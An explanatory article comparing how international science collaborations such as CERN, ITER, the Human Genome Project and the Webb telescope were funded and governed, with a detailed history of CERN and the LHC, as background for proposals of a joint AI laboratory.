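# International big-science collaborations from CERN to ITER, and what their record implies for a joint AI laboratory

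## What an international big-science collaboration is

An international big-science collaboration is a research project so large that several countries pay for and govern its facility or programme together. CERN, the particle physics laboratory on the French-Swiss border near Geneva, is the oldest of the famous examples. Others are the Human Genome Project, which worked out the sequence of human DNA between 1990 and 2003; the James Webb Space Telescope, which NASA built with European and Canadian partners; and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in the south of France. The OECD's *Very Large Research Infrastructures* describes facilities on this scale as "unique, complex undertakings with a strong international dimension". Because each one is the first of its kind, its builders cannot know exactly what it will cost.

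Countries usually collaborate on big science to share the cost, though seldom for that reason alone. In *CERN, a working example of global scientific collaboration*, Schukraft (2004), a physicist at the laboratory, writes that the founders' main aim was to do research that no single country could afford. Schukraft adds that other aims mattered at least as much, including keeping Europe's best scientists from leaving and rebuilding trust between countries that had recently been at war.

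People who want governments to develop advanced AI jointly often take CERN as their model, and as evidence that rivals can build a frontier laboratory together. "CERN for AI" is a label for several different proposals. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the reasoning behind it. The computers that train leading AI systems are expensive capital equipment, much like a particle accelerator, so countries could share the cost. The paper also notes that CERN, ITER and the International Space Station all involved cooperation among geopolitical rivals. Sceptics cite ITER as evidence that such projects run late and over budget.

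European states founded CERN, and the Soviet Union never joined. As Sastry and colleagues note, the Soviet Union had cooperation agreements with the laboratory from 1967, and Russia was an observer from 1991 to 2022. By contrast, the United States, China and Russia are all full members of ITER, the cautionary example. CERN and ITER also differ in how they collect money, how they make decisions and how members can leave, and those differences could explain more about their records than the fact that both are international. Sastry and colleagues concede that there is no broad agreement on how to govern an AI project.

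### Four ways to organise a shared project

CERN is a treaty organisation, a body that states create by convention, with its own legal status, budget and staff. Its members contribute mainly cash, which the organisation spends itself. Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), as amended in 1971, the governing council sets the scale of contributions every three years, based on each country's average national income. Each state has one vote regardless of what it pays, and the budget passes with two-thirds of the states present and voting. A large contributor can therefore lose a vote on spending and still owe its share. However, a state pays only for the programmes it has joined, and it can stay out of a new one as long as it takes part in at least one of the laboratory's basic programmes.

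Leaving CERN is fairly easy. A member gives written notice and leaves at the end of the following financial year, unless it has committed to a programme for a longer minimum period. The accelerators stay where they are, and the remaining members pay for them. If fewer than five states remain, the organisation dissolves, and any surplus goes to the states that are members at the time.

ITER is a treaty organisation too, but its members contribute mostly components rather than cash. The seven signatories are China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom, the European Union's atomic energy community. Under the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006), each member provides components through its own national body, called a Domestic Agency, and pays some cash to the central organisation.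 Most of the money therefore never passes through ITER's accounts. The director-general must ensure that every component is fit for use, but Domestic Agencies hold the contracts with the manufacturers for most of them.

Any one of ITER's seven members can block the most important decisions, because the total budget, the split of costs, the choice of director-general and the admission of new members all need unanimity. On other questions the members look for consensus and, if they fail, hold a vote weighted to reflect their contributions. Work can move from one member to another only if the members concerned agree, so a member that is making a part badly can refuse to give it up. No member could withdraw during the agreement's first ten years, and Euratom, as host, cannot withdraw at all. A member that leaves still owes its share of the construction cost and, if the reactor is already operating,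 its share of the cost of dismantling it.

The Human Genome Project was a consortium of centres, each funded from within its own country, with no treaty or shared budget. American agencies paid American laboratories, and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, paid the main British one. Funders in France, Germany, Japan and China supported their own centres. The centres agreed on standards and on who would sequence which stretch of DNA. No central council could give a centre orders, although its funder could cut its grant. If a centre dropped out, another could take over its stretch, since they all did much the same kind of work.

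CERN's experiments work in a similar way, so "the CERN model" can mean two different arrangements. The treaty organisation provides the accelerator, while groups of universities and institutes build the detectors that record the collisions. According to Schukraft, one of these groups, ALICE, had about 1,000 people from more than 80 institutions in some 30 countries in 2004, and was building a detector for roughly 150 million Swiss francs. National funding agencies paid the participating groups directly. Italy covered well over a fifth of the construction money, and Cuba contributed four scientists and 45,000 francs. The members set out their commitments in a memorandum of understanding, which was flexible enough to let very small participants in but did not legally bind anyone to pay.

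The James Webb Space Telescope belongs to the last type, a mission that one agency leads with junior partners. NASA's *Initiation and Development of International Cooperation in Space and Aeronautics Programs* (1999) sets out its general policy that partners do not pay each other. Each funds its own commitments, which need not be equal. NASA signed an agreement on the telescope with the European Space Agency (ESA, 2007) and a separate one with Canada that gave NASA overall responsibility (NASA, 2007). According to ESA's *Europe's role in Webb*, Europe supplied one instrument, half of another, the rocket and 15 scientists for the operations centre, and its astronomers got access to the telescope in return.

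Here the lead agency can overrule its partners on the mission as a whole, and the US Congress can overrule the lead agency. The lead agency's withdrawal would also do more damage than a partner's. NASA could have replaced ESA's rocket and instrument if ESA had pulled out before launch, though it would have been expensive. The Europeans and Canadians would have had only components, not a working telescope, if NASA had left.

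### Paying in parts

An in-kind contribution is a share of a project that a member provides as finished components or services instead of money, such as a part for ITER or a space telescope. Governments like the arrangement because of fair return (*juste retour*), the expectation that a member's industry receives contracts in proportion to what the member pays. A country that covers a fifth of the budget expects its firms to win about a fifth of the work. In an organisation funded in cash, this expectation conflicts with giving each contract to the best bidder, and CERN's convention does not guarantee fair return. With an in-kind contribution, the member knows in advance that its own industry will get the work, because it spends the money at home. Its engineers also learn how to make the part.

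The arrangement also makes the project's total cost hard to determine. According to the European Commission, the technical papers that the parties agreed alongside the ITER treaty included a document of "Value Estimates". Each member's contribution is based on these estimates, not on actual costs. If a part costs twice as much to make as expected, the member covers the excess from its own budget, and that excess may never appear in a total for the project.

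The larger difficulty is timing. Suppose two countries, Arland and Belmark, are building a ring-shaped steel chamber. Each makes one half, and the halves must be joined before anything else can go inside. Both halves are due in January 2030. The assembly hall and its staff cost 60 million euros a year, which the two countries split equally.

Arland delivers on time. Belmark's factory finds faulty welds and delivers in January 2031. The average delay across the two halves is six months, but the chamber is twelve months late, because assembly starts when the last part arrives. Meanwhile the hall and its staff cost another 60 million euros, of which Arland pays 30 million for a delay it did not cause. (If the staff can do useful work elsewhere on the machine, the loss is smaller.)

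With a cash budget, the managers would have held the contract themselves and could have penalised the factory or hired another one. Under a rule like ITER's, they would need Belmark's consent to move the work, and a new manufacturer starting from nothing might take longer than a year anyway, so they wait. Once Arland hears that Belmark is in trouble, it also has little reason to hurry with its own next part, since finishing early gains it nothing.

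The more parts a project needs, the more likely it is that at least one will arrive late. If each part has an independent 90% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all of them do is 81% for two parts, 35% for ten and 12% for twenty. Real delays are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the trend.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the projects in Artemis, NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon, also depend on one another, so a delay in one can delay all of them. The genome consortium was much less vulnerable to such delays because, when one centre ran late, the DNA that the others had already sequenced was still useful.

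### Baselines, life-cycle costs and caps

A project is late or over budget only relative to its baseline, the officially adopted scope, schedule and cost against which its progress is measured. NASA sets its baselines fairly late, according to GAO's *NASA* (2026), an annual review of the agency's major projects. Senior officials commit the agency to a cost and a date only after engineers complete a preliminary design. Earlier figures are estimates, and critics who quote the earliest one are often comparing a finished machine with a rough early design.

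Life-cycle cost covers a project from design through construction and launch to the end of planned operation. The definition in the United States Code's *Baselines and cost controls* also includes maintaining and retiring the project and paying civil servants. Many publicly quoted costs cover much less, often construction alone, so people can honestly give very different costs for the same machine.

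A cost cap is a spending ceiling, set by a legislature or governing council, that a project needs new approval to exceed. GAO recorded that in 2011 Congress capped the Webb telescope's formulation and development costs, which cover everything up to the start of operations, at 8 billion US dollars. SpacePolicyOnline's *GAO* gives the life-cycle cost at that stage as 8.835 billion dollars, which also includes running the telescope after launch. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The James Webb Space Telescope* (2018), NASA would have to stop work if it breached the cap, unless Congress passed a law allowing it to continue.

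US law applies a weaker version of this to every NASA project with a life-cycle cost above 250 million dollars. If the managers of a project with a development baseline of 1 billion dollars expect to overspend by 150 million, or to miss a milestone by six months, NASA must report to Congress. If the overrun will exceed 300 million, NASA must stop spending on the project 18 months after that report, except to shut it down, unless Congress has authorised it to continue. A project that Congress allows to continue gets a new baseline.

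CERN and ITER have no legislature above them, so their councils approve budget increases. The voting rules make this easier at CERN, where two-thirds of the voting states can raise the budget, than at ITER, where all seven members must agree to raise the total budget.

### Four tests of success

Arguments about these projects tend to stay unresolved because "success" can mean four different things, and a project can succeed in one sense but fail in another.

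The simplest test of a collaboration is whether its members built what they set out to build and whether it works. The test is harder to apply if they scaled back the design to save money.

Whether a project met its baseline depends on which baseline is used. NASA gave the Webb telescope a new one in 2011, with a life-cycle cost of 8.8 billion dollars and a launch in October 2018. GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2012) put that cost at almost nine times the 1999 projection and the launch more than a decade later than projected. GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2016) found the project on track to meet the 2011 cost and launch date. The telescope's cost multiplied even though one agency led and managed it throughout, so shared governance cannot be the only cause of overruns, and it may not fully explain ITER's.

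Another test of a collaboration is the science it produces. A machine that is finished late can still transform its field, and finishing on time doesn't guarantee important results. Schukraft put the time between the first ideas for the experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider and their first data at almost 20 years, so an early judgment of the science is usually worthless. Nobody can apply this test to ITER yet because it has not started operating.

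The last test is whether the project kept its members together, which matters most to anyone hoping to bind rivals into a joint laboratory. It is also the easiest test to misread, because members can stay because they are satisfied or because leaving is difficult. A CERN member can usually leave at the end of the following year, whereas an ITER member that left would still owe its share of the construction costs. Staying in ITER is therefore much weaker evidence that a member thinks the project is worthwhile.

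## How CERN was founded, 1949 to 1959

After the Second World War, European physicists could not afford the instruments their field needed. The most important was the accelerator, a machine that drives particles such as protons to very high speeds so that physicists can study their collisions with matter. A large accelerator in California began producing discoveries in 1947. Kowarski (1961) writes in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* that by about 1950 no single European country seemed willing to pay for one that could compete.

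Lew Kowarski, a physicist who advised French diplomats and later ran part of the new laboratory, describes CERN's origin as a meeting between scientists looking for large equipment and politicians looking for something Europe could do jointly. They met partly by accident. A United Nations commission on controlling atomic energy had called in physicists as experts, and they got to know one another and learned to work with diplomats. Some of them were soon talking privately about a laboratory funded by several governments.

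### From Lausanne to Florence

The first public proposal came on 9 December 1949, at a cultural conference in Lausanne organised by the European Movement, which campaigned for European unity. Raoul Dautry, the administrator of France's atomic energy commission, read out a message from Louis de Broglie, a French Nobel laureate in physics. De Broglie proposed a laboratory that would stand outside the participating nations and have more money than any national one. His precedent was the International Bureau of Weights and Measures near Paris, which countries had run jointly for decades. He expected countries to cooperate more easily in science than in other fields, because fewer material and national interests were involved.

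De Broglie did not say what the laboratory should study. Dautry's own speech and the conference's resolution both mentioned nuclear physics. This was an awkward choice because, as Kowarski explains, governments would spend money on anything atomic but also wanted to keep it secret. High-energy physics, the study of particles with accelerators, was far enough from uranium fission to avoid the secrecy, yet close enough that a joint success might help each country's own nuclear programme.

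Isidor Rabi, a Nobel laureate and member of the US delegation, took the idea to the June 1950 conference of UNESCO, the United Nations' scientific and cultural organisation, in Florence. He had already discussed high-energy physics with Edoardo Amaldi, a leading Italian physicist. His resolution authorised UNESCO to help set up regional research centres in fields where one country's effort was not enough. The resolution didn't specify a field, but according to The New York Times' *An Atomic Center in Europe Is Urged* (1950), Rabi proposed starting with a nuclear physics laboratory in Western Europe, equipped with a cyclotron like those at several American universities. He wanted UNESCO to spend about 5,000 dollars on choosing a site and estimating the cost, and the participating countries to pay for building and running the laboratory.

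### Why the United States backed the laboratory

CERN's own account, *Origins*, credits a handful of visionary European scientists who wanted to unite their colleagues and share rising costs. It describes Rabi's resolution as "a further push". Kowarski's account is similar and draws on his own involvement, his colleagues' help and the founding documents, several of which he reprints. The documents are good evidence of what people proposed and signed, but they contain little about what Washington wanted.

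The historian John Krige argues in *I. I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN* (2004) that Rabi was pursuing American foreign policy as well as helping European colleagues. In 1950 few people distinguished accelerator research from the rest of nuclear physics, and Europeans had reason to fear that the United States would obstruct it. Rabi had the State Department's authorisation, so they took his speech as a sign that the United States would not.

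Rabi wanted accelerators but no reactor, although his model, Brookhaven, a laboratory near New York that nine universities shared, had both. He said that governments associated reactors with atomic power, and would put their national interests and their private arrangements with Washington first. Krige adds a second reason, West Germany. Allied law still banned applied nuclear physics and reactor construction there, and in 1948 the American military government had refused to let scientists in Göttingen have even a modest accelerator built. The French were promoting a European research reactor, which, according to Krige (2005) in *CERN's Early History Revisited*, "would necessarily exclude Germany". A laboratory with only accelerators could admit the Germans while confining them to non-military work under joint control. France had proposed much the same treatment for German coal and steel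 a month earlier, in the Schuman Plan.

The United States also stood to gain scientifically. President Truman had recently backed the hydrogen bomb, and some American physicists were returning to weapons work, so having Europeans do more of the basic research would be useful. Krige suggests that American visitors could also use the laboratory to learn informally what foreign scientists could do.

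Krige bases these claims on UNESCO's press release about Rabi's proposal, a State Department report of May 1950 from a panel on which Rabi sat, Rabi's papers and later interviews, and the rules governing German science. The evidence is strongest on West German membership. The New York Times reported at the time that Rabi counted West German scientists among the project's supporters, although West Germany did not yet belong to UNESCO. The link between Germany and the missing reactor is an inference about motive, which Krige presents as a suggestion in the abstract of *Isidor I. Rabi and CERN* (2005). The evidence for the intelligence argument is weaker still, because the passages he quotes from the State Department report concern scientific exchange in general.

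Herwig Schopper, a former head of CERN, objected that Rabi had mostly summarised proposals Europeans had already made. Schopper (2005), in *Cern's Early History Revisited*, quotes Rabi as saying that after the resolution passed, "I bowed out, since this was to be a European affair". Schopper also recalls Rabi's hope that CERN would be a peaceful counterpart to the atomic bomb. Krige replied that he was trying to explain American policy, not to decide who deserved the credit.

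Both accounts can be right. Europeans had the idea and did nearly all the work. They had their own reason to prefer accelerators, which avoided the secrecy around fission, and might well have chosen them without Rabi. But it is hard to see how West Germany could have joined against American wishes. At this stage the United States gave permission and encouragement but no money. A British delegate suggested using Marshall Plan funds, the American aid for rebuilding Europe, and Rabi asked about them in Paris without success. Krige argued that the world accelerator some physicists hoped to build would have to suit American and European foreign policy as well as their scientific interests.

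### A small provisional organisation

The Florence resolution gave Pierre Auger, the French physicist who directed natural sciences at UNESCO, the authority to act but no money for a detailed study. Italy, France and Belgium soon together pledged about 10,000 dollars. With Amaldi's help, Auger then chose a board of consultants. They served in a personal capacity and reported to him, whereas governments usually appoint experts to represent them in planning an international organisation. This arrangement let physicists largely settle what to build before governments formally met to discuss it.

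The consultants first met in May 1951 and proposed two machines, one as powerful as any in the world and a smaller, more conventional one that would let experiments start early. They also recommended beginning with a provisional organisation that would only draw up plans, which they expected to take 12 to 18 months and cost 200,000 to 250,000 dollars. Member states could use all the designs freely, so even a government that later dropped out would keep the benefit of the plans it had helped pay for.

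UNESCO invited all its European members to a conference in Paris in December 1951. The Eastern European countries did not respond, and the Soviet Union did not join UNESCO until 1954. As a result, almost all the countries that formed CERN were on the same side in the Cold War, although they had recently been at war. The exception was Yugoslavia, a communist state that had broken with Moscow. The Soviet bloc later founded a rival laboratory at Dubna, near Moscow.

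Eleven governments signed an agreement creating the provisional council on 15 February 1952. Enough of them ratified it within three months, which Kowarski attributes to the small sum involved. The council made Amaldi secretary-general. He kept his university post in Rome while coordinating four planning groups whose senior staff worked part-time and lived in seven countries. He also had to present the budget, collect the money and deal with governments. Pestre (1984), in *L'organisation européenne pour la recherche nucléaire (CERN)*, gives "scientific administrators" part of the credit for the laboratory's success, and Amaldi and Auger fit that description.

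The larger machine the council had approved was a proton synchrotron, a ring-shaped accelerator, with an energy of at least 10 GeV (10 billion electronvolts). In 1952 physicists at Brookhaven invented strong focusing, an arrangement of magnets that keeps the beam narrow, so that a machine of a given cost can reach a higher energy. CERN's designers adopted it and raised their target to 20 to 30 GeV, although nobody had built such a machine and they had to run many basic experiments first. The Americans helped them, then started a similar machine of their own.

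Estimates of the cost rose too. In Florence some delegates had thought of a laboratory costing more than 3 million dollars. The provisional organisation's first seven-year budget, in autumn 1952, was 27.3 million dollars, or 120 million Swiss francs at the time, but it covered two accelerators and an entire laboratory. By March 1953 the estimate was 130 million francs, which the council noted without formally approving. Physics Today's *International Physics Labs* (1952) reported that planners expected to need no more than 1 million dollars a year after the seven years.

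Copenhagen, Geneva, Arnhem in the Netherlands and Longjumeau near Paris competed to host the laboratory. Some experts wanted to build on an existing national centre, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr's institute in Copenhagen was the obvious candidate. The council preferred a new site that would belong to no member's national programme. It chose Geneva in October 1952 but left the theoretical work in Copenhagen under Bohr for the first few years. Some people in Geneva then opposed the laboratory, and the local authorities had to campaign for it. More than 70% of voters supported it in a referendum.

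### Why Britain hesitated

British scientists took part from the first consultants' meeting, but their government took part in the provisional organisation only as an observer. In October 1952, a member of parliament asked why, and a minister replied that the government had "not so far deemed it necessary to become formal members" (Hansard 1952, the parliamentary record). Two days later, another member said this seemed inconsistent with the prime minister's speeches on European unity. Winston Churchill answered that "there are a lot of strange things in the world", and Hansard (1952) records no further explanation from him.

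Britain needed a joint laboratory less than most countries did because it had its own accelerators, including one at Liverpool and a proton synchrotron under construction at Birmingham. Chapters by Belloni, Hermann and Krige in the first volume of *History of CERN* describe an early British "period of detachment" and growing opposition to the UNESCO plan, both in Britain and on the continent. The British offered the use of the Liverpool machine.

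Kowarski dates the change to December 1952, when Amaldi visited London. The government's Department of Scientific and Industrial Research then took more interest. Its head, Ben Lockspeiser, played a leading part in the council's January talks on the convention and on how to divide the cost, and by February 1953 he was helping to write the terms for joining. According to Hansard (1953), the government was by then ready to join in principle if the terms were acceptable.

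Amaldi's visit was probably only part of the reason. By the end of 1952 Britain could see a site, a budget and a design for a machine far more powerful than its own, none of which had existed a year earlier. It had also lost little by waiting. Britain made a voluntary contribution as an observer, and its atomic research centre at Harwell worked on the synchrotron from 1951, according to an informal history from the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory (RAL). Kowarski thought the difference between observer and member was barely noticeable.

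### What the 1953 convention required

Twelve states, including Britain, signed CERN's convention in Paris on 1 July 1953. Under its original text, the organisation "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. These duties apply to the laboratory, not to its members' own research. A member can withhold any information it considers sensitive for its security, so France, for example, could join and keep its reactor work secret.

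Every member had to help pay for a basic programme. This consisted of the proton synchrotron, a smaller accelerator called a synchro-cyclotron, the buildings and equipment they needed, their operation, and cooperation in areas such as theory and training. Any further project counted as a supplementary programme and needed the approval of two-thirds of all members. A state that declined to pay for one had no right to take part in it or, in general, to vote on it. The convention thus limited what members had to build together but set no ceiling on total spending.

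Contributions followed national income. France and Britain each started at 23.84%, West Germany at 17.70% and Greece at 0.97%. No state had to pay more than 30% of the basic programme before 1955, or more than 25% from then on. Under the 1953 convention, the budget needed only a simple majority of the states voting, not the two-thirds required today. Each state had one vote, so the seven smallest contributors could have outvoted the other five while paying less than a fifth of the cost.

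In practice the council sought wider agreement on important matters. In October 1953 almost every country wanted Cornelis Bakker, the Dutch physicist in charge of the smaller accelerator, as the first director-general, but West Germany, represented by Werner Heisenberg, objected. The convention required only a two-thirds majority for the post, but Kowarski recalls in *CERN's First Director-General, 1954-1955* that members considered unanimity essential and put off the decision. West Germany, whose admission Rabi had proposed only three years earlier, could thus delay the laboratory's most important appointment. The members eventually appointed Felix Bloch, a Swiss-American Nobel laureate whom Bohr and Heisenberg favoured. Bloch left after a year, partly because the job left him too little time for research, and Bakker succeeded him.

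Leaving CERN was also harder at first than it is now. No member could give notice until the convention had been in force for seven years, so none could withdraw before autumn 1961. CERN's founders, like ITER's later, kept members committed through the riskiest part of construction and made exit easy only afterwards.

### From signature to first beam

The convention would take effect once seven states had ratified it, provided they included Switzerland and accounted for at least 75% of the contributions. Britain ratified in December 1953, but the members could not reach 75% without France or West Germany, which together were due to pay more than 41%. Both ratified on 29 September 1954, according to CVCE, a European history archive, and the convention came into force that day.

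The council did not wait for ratification. In the fifteen months after the signing, it moved the synchrotron's designers to Geneva, hired staff with only a moral commitment that their jobs would last, and began digging on 17 May 1954. By the end of September the organisation had 120 staff and had spent about 3.7 million Swiss francs since 1952. If ratification had failed, much of this would have been wasted. Kowarski calls the decision an act of faith, and thinks it was possible because scientists had helped plan the organisation throughout and had a specific, ambitious machine to build.

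The convention was signed just over three and a half years after de Broglie's message and took effect nearly five years after it. The synchro-cyclotron started up in 1957, about three years after the convention took effect. The Proton Synchrotron followed in November 1959, ahead of its American counterpart. That was almost ten years after Lausanne and five years after the convention took effect, but the designers had begun work in 1952.

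## CERN's large accelerators, from the 1960s to the proposed successor of the Large Hadron Collider

By the 1960s CERN's physicists wanted a 300 GeV proton accelerator, with about ten times the energy of the Proton Synchrotron. They planned to put it at a second laboratory elsewhere in Europe, and several member states offered sites. In June 1968 Britain announced that it would not take part, mainly because of the cost. It could refuse without leaving CERN because the convention let members stay out of new programmes. The remaining states could not agree on a site.

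In 1970 John Adams, the British engineer who led the project, proposed digging the ring beside the existing laboratory and using the Proton Synchrotron as an injector, a smaller accelerator that accelerates particles before they enter the main ring. This made the machine much cheaper and ended the contest over the site. Britain rejoined the project, the council approved the plan in February 1971, and the Super Proton Synchrotron (SPS) started up in 1976.

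CERN has reused its old machines ever since. Schopper (2015), in *Some remarks concerning the Cost/Benefit Analysis applied to LHC at CERN*, explains that each main accelerator, the largest of its time, became an injector for the next. The SPS was also used as a collider. In 1976 the Italian physicist Carlo Rubbia proposed using its ring to collide protons with antiprotons, their antimatter counterparts, to find the W and Z, the particles that carry the weak nuclear force, which causes some kinds of radioactivity. Luciano Maiani, who headed CERN from 1999 to 2003, recalls that the director of Fermilab, the main American accelerator laboratory, was not interested in the idea. According to Maiani and Bonolis (2017), in *The LHC Timeline*, CERN had the collider running by 1981 and found both particles in 1983.

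The next machine, the Large Electron-Positron collider (LEP), needed a new tunnel. Schopper, who led CERN at the time, writes that a ring of 20 to 22 km would have been enough. CERN chose 27 km so that a more powerful proton collider could use the tunnel later. Because of the extra length, about 5 km of the tunnel ran through bad rock under the Jura mountains, where water broke in and delayed LEP by about a year.

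Members also disagreed about the tunnel's width. Britain and other northern countries wanted it narrow to keep LEP cheap, and Maiani suspects that they hoped LEP would be CERN's last machine. The members compromised on a tunnel with room for one ring of proton magnets. A proton collider normally needs two, because beams with the same charge need opposite magnetic fields to circulate in opposite directions. In 1985 Giorgio Brianti, an engineer at CERN, designed a single magnet that could hold both beams, and his design became the basis of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC).

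CERN built LEP, which ran from 1989 to 2000, without raising members' annual contributions. Britain nevertheless held an inquiry in 1984 into whether to remain a member. Its scientific adviser was the physicist Christopher Llewellyn Smith, who later headed CERN, according to AIP's *Christopher Llewellyn Smith*. Britain then pressed for a review of CERN itself. The review panel wanted the laboratory to shed 500 of its 3,500 staff within two years, according to Turney's *Report Critical of CERN Fails to Identify Savings*. Britain wanted savings, but severance payments would have raised costs at first.

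### The Superconducting Super Collider

The LHC had a much larger American rival, the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC), which was to occupy a ring in Texas about 83 km in circumference. Its planned energy was about three times what the LHC achieves today, according to Canelli (2026) in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*.

In 1987 the US Department of Energy estimated that the Superconducting Super Collider would cost 4.4 billion dollars in 1988 prices. By 1991 its estimate was 8.25 billion, which included expected inflation, and in 1993 some estimates exceeded 10 billion. The department was counting on about 1.7 billion dollars from abroad but secured only small pledges. Japan, its main hope, never committed government money.

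The Americans had asked Europeans for money too. Maiani, citing Schopper's memoir, says that a European delegation to Washington was told that Europe should contribute 100 to 200 million dollars. The Americans had already settled the project, so the Europeans would have paid without being able to influence it, and they declined.

Rubbia argued that the LHC could partly make up for its lower energy by producing far more collisions, since a few would be unusually energetic. Maiani was not entirely convinced, because the SSC could have raised its collision rate later, while the LHC could not easily raise its energy. But the LHC was much cheaper, since the tunnel and the laboratory around it already existed. In October 1993, after the United States had spent about $2 billion on the SSC, Congress cancelled it.

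### Approval in two stages

The cancellation removed the LHC's competitor but made some European governments wonder why they should pay for something the Americans had given up. Hansard (1994) records that in June 1994 Germany and Britain withheld their approval until the council settled whether the host countries should pay extra. Physics Today reported that autumn that the two were demanding 290 million Swiss francs from France and Switzerland, about 10% of the machine's cost. The hosts replied that nothing in CERN's constitution required this.

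The council approved the LHC in December 1994. Under the terms that CERN (1994) announced, the collider would start in 2004 at 10 TeV (10 trillion electronvolts) and reach its full 14 TeV in 2008. Maiani calls this two-stage plan the "missing magnet proposal", because the first stage would have only two-thirds of the magnets. CERN could build the full machine straight away if non-members offered enough money by 1997. Maiani and many others doubted that the two-stage plan would work technically, so finding the outside money was vital. France and Switzerland agreed to voluntary contributions, which Europhysics News (1995) put at about 200 million francs.

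The members' budget would shrink in real terms, although they called it constant. They agreed not to adjust contributions for inflation until 1998, and then to raise them by 1% a year while assuming inflation of 2%. On those assumptions, contributions would lose about 12% of their purchasing power by 2004.

The council also qualified its rule of one vote per state. From then on, a budget recommendation needed the support of a majority of states, and those states had to contribute at least 70% of CERN's income between them. Germany, which paid 22.5%, could not block a budget alone but could do so together with Britain.

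### Germany's cut and the foreign money

In August 1996 Germany, still paying for reunification, announced that it had to reduce its contribution again. Physics Today's *CERN Council Decides to Build LHC Now and Pay for It Later* (1997) reports that the other members refused to give Germany another special discount and argued about how far to cut everyone's dues. Germany threatened to leave CERN and rejoin on different terms. Christopher Llewellyn Smith, by then director-general, said that outvoting Germany and Britain would not have led to a stable solution, since the two countries paid more than a third of the budget of 938 million francs.

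Times Higher Education's *Collider slides off course* (1996) reported that a funding cut could delay the LHC beyond 2005 and endanger the American contribution. The timing was awkward because CERN was asking non-members for money. American officials had made clear that their contribution should improve the collider, not save the member states money.

In December 1996 the council agreed to build the full 14 TeV machine by 2005 for 2.6 billion francs. It also cut member states' contributions to 7.5% below the level planned in 1994, and to 9.3% below it from 2001. Maiani estimates that the reductions cost CERN 600 to 700 million francs over the construction period. To make up the difference, CERN cut salaries in exchange for extra leave, closed some experiments, and planned to borrow from banks and finish paying for the machine up to three years after completing it. The Dutch delegate, Bernard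 de Wit, warned that the plan left no contingency.

The United States tentatively committed 530 million dollars in equipment for the LHC, about 200 million of it for the accelerator and the rest for two detectors. Japan, Canada, India, Russia and Israel also contributed. Previously, non-members had usually helped to pay for detectors but not accelerators. The SSC's cancellation changed that, because it left American physicists with nowhere else to go and CERN thought it fair to charge for access. The cancellation also freed American money, and Maiani recalls that a panel under the physicist Sidney Drell recommended spending some of it on the LHC.

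### The overrun of 2001

CERN had no spare money in its budget, which made other choices harder. In 2000, just before LEP was due to close, its detectors recorded a few collisions that might have produced the Higgs boson. This was the last undiscovered particle in the standard theory of particle physics, where it accounts for why other particles have mass. Many physicists wanted to run LEP for another year. Maiani's staff estimated that halting construction of the LHC for that long would cost about 120 million francs. The council would not provide the money, so Maiani shut LEP down. He turned out to be right, because the LHC later found the Higgs at a mass of 125 GeV, not the 114 GeV that LEP's results had suggested.

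The LHC's costs were already rising. In 1999 the first bids for its magnets came in at about twice the planned price. Lyn Evans, who led the project, turned them down and did more development work, expecting manufacturers to charge less once they understood the risks. The 2001 bids were lower, but still about 30% above plan. Evans could refuse the first bids because CERN paid for most of the machine in cash and held the contracts itself. ITER's managers usually cannot do this, because ITER's members supply most of its components.

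Maiani then ordered an estimate of everything CERN needed to finish the collider. In September 2001 he told the members' finance committee that the extra cost was 850 million francs. About 480 million of this was for the machine, which cost 18% more than planned. Another 150 million was for computing and 50 million for CERN's share of the detectors. The remainder included installation, work on the injectors and waste disposal, which CERN had always treated as general laboratory expenses. Maiani blames a habit of "planning for success", in which a manager who needed 100 had to promise to deliver for 80, and CERN budgeted 80.

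He also presented possible future projects alongside the overrun, which brought the total to over a billion francs. The Dutch delegate asked him to resign on the spot. He later considered presenting them together a serious mistake.

Maiani set up five internal task forces to find savings, and the council appointed an External Review Committee chaired by Robert Aymar, who was then director of ITER and later succeeded Maiani at CERN. According to Physics Today's *Recipe for LHC Success* (2002), the committee called for detailed spending records, a contingency fund and new managerial responsibilities. CERN Courier's *Committee affirms LHC as global priority* (2002) reported that the recovery plan also cut back the existing research programme.

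Maiani planned to find roughly half the money within CERN and take the rest from later years' budgets, without asking members for more. In 2002 CERN borrowed 300 million euros from the European Investment Bank to cover part of the gap. Canelli writes that CERN shed about 800 permanent posts over the construction period. The members did not pay more, but CERN did less other research and the collider took longer to finish.

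The LHC's cost depends on what is included. Adding the machine's overrun to the original 2.6 billion francs gives about 3.1 billion. Physics World's *CERN to find funds for costly collider* (2001) put the accelerator at 3.7 billion, presumably because it counted more of the associated work. Florio, Forte and Sirtori, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the Large Hadron Collider to 2025 and beyond* (2015), included the in-kind contributions but only a tenth of CERN's administrative costs, reasoning that CERN would have had most of those anyway. Schopper doubts that any such sum is the true cost, because the LHC reused LEP's tunnel, assembly halls and cooling plants.

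### Accident and discovery

CERN sent the first beam around the LHC on 10 September 2008. Nine days later an electrical connection between two magnets failed, and the escaping liquid helium damaged dozens of other magnets. *LHC's Repairs Will Cost More and Take Even Longer Than Hoped* (Strickland, 2008) reported that CERN expected the repairs to cost $21 million and last until about late June 2009. The collider restarted in November 2009, more than four years after the date set in 1996.

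CERN first ran the collider at half its design energy to protect the remaining connections. This was enough for ATLAS and CMS, the two largest detectors, to find the Higgs boson in 2012. CERN later raised the energy to 13.6 TeV, just short of the planned 14 TeV. The LHC missed its schedule and budget but achieved its main scientific aim.

### How much the treaty budget explains

A popular explanation for why the LHC was built and the SSC was cancelled is that Congress voted on the SSC's money every year, whereas a treaty bound CERN's members to pay. Takahiko Kondo, who co-led Japan's part in ATLAS, told Physics Today that funding for the LHC should not depend on yearly budget struggles. He called the SSC's cancellation a nightmare.

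The treaty did help in 2001. Members paid their contributions to CERN as a whole, not to the LHC, so cancelling the collider would not automatically have saved them money. The overrun was also less than one year of CERN's income, so the laboratory could absorb it by borrowing, cutting other work and taking longer. The SSC had no comparable income of its own.

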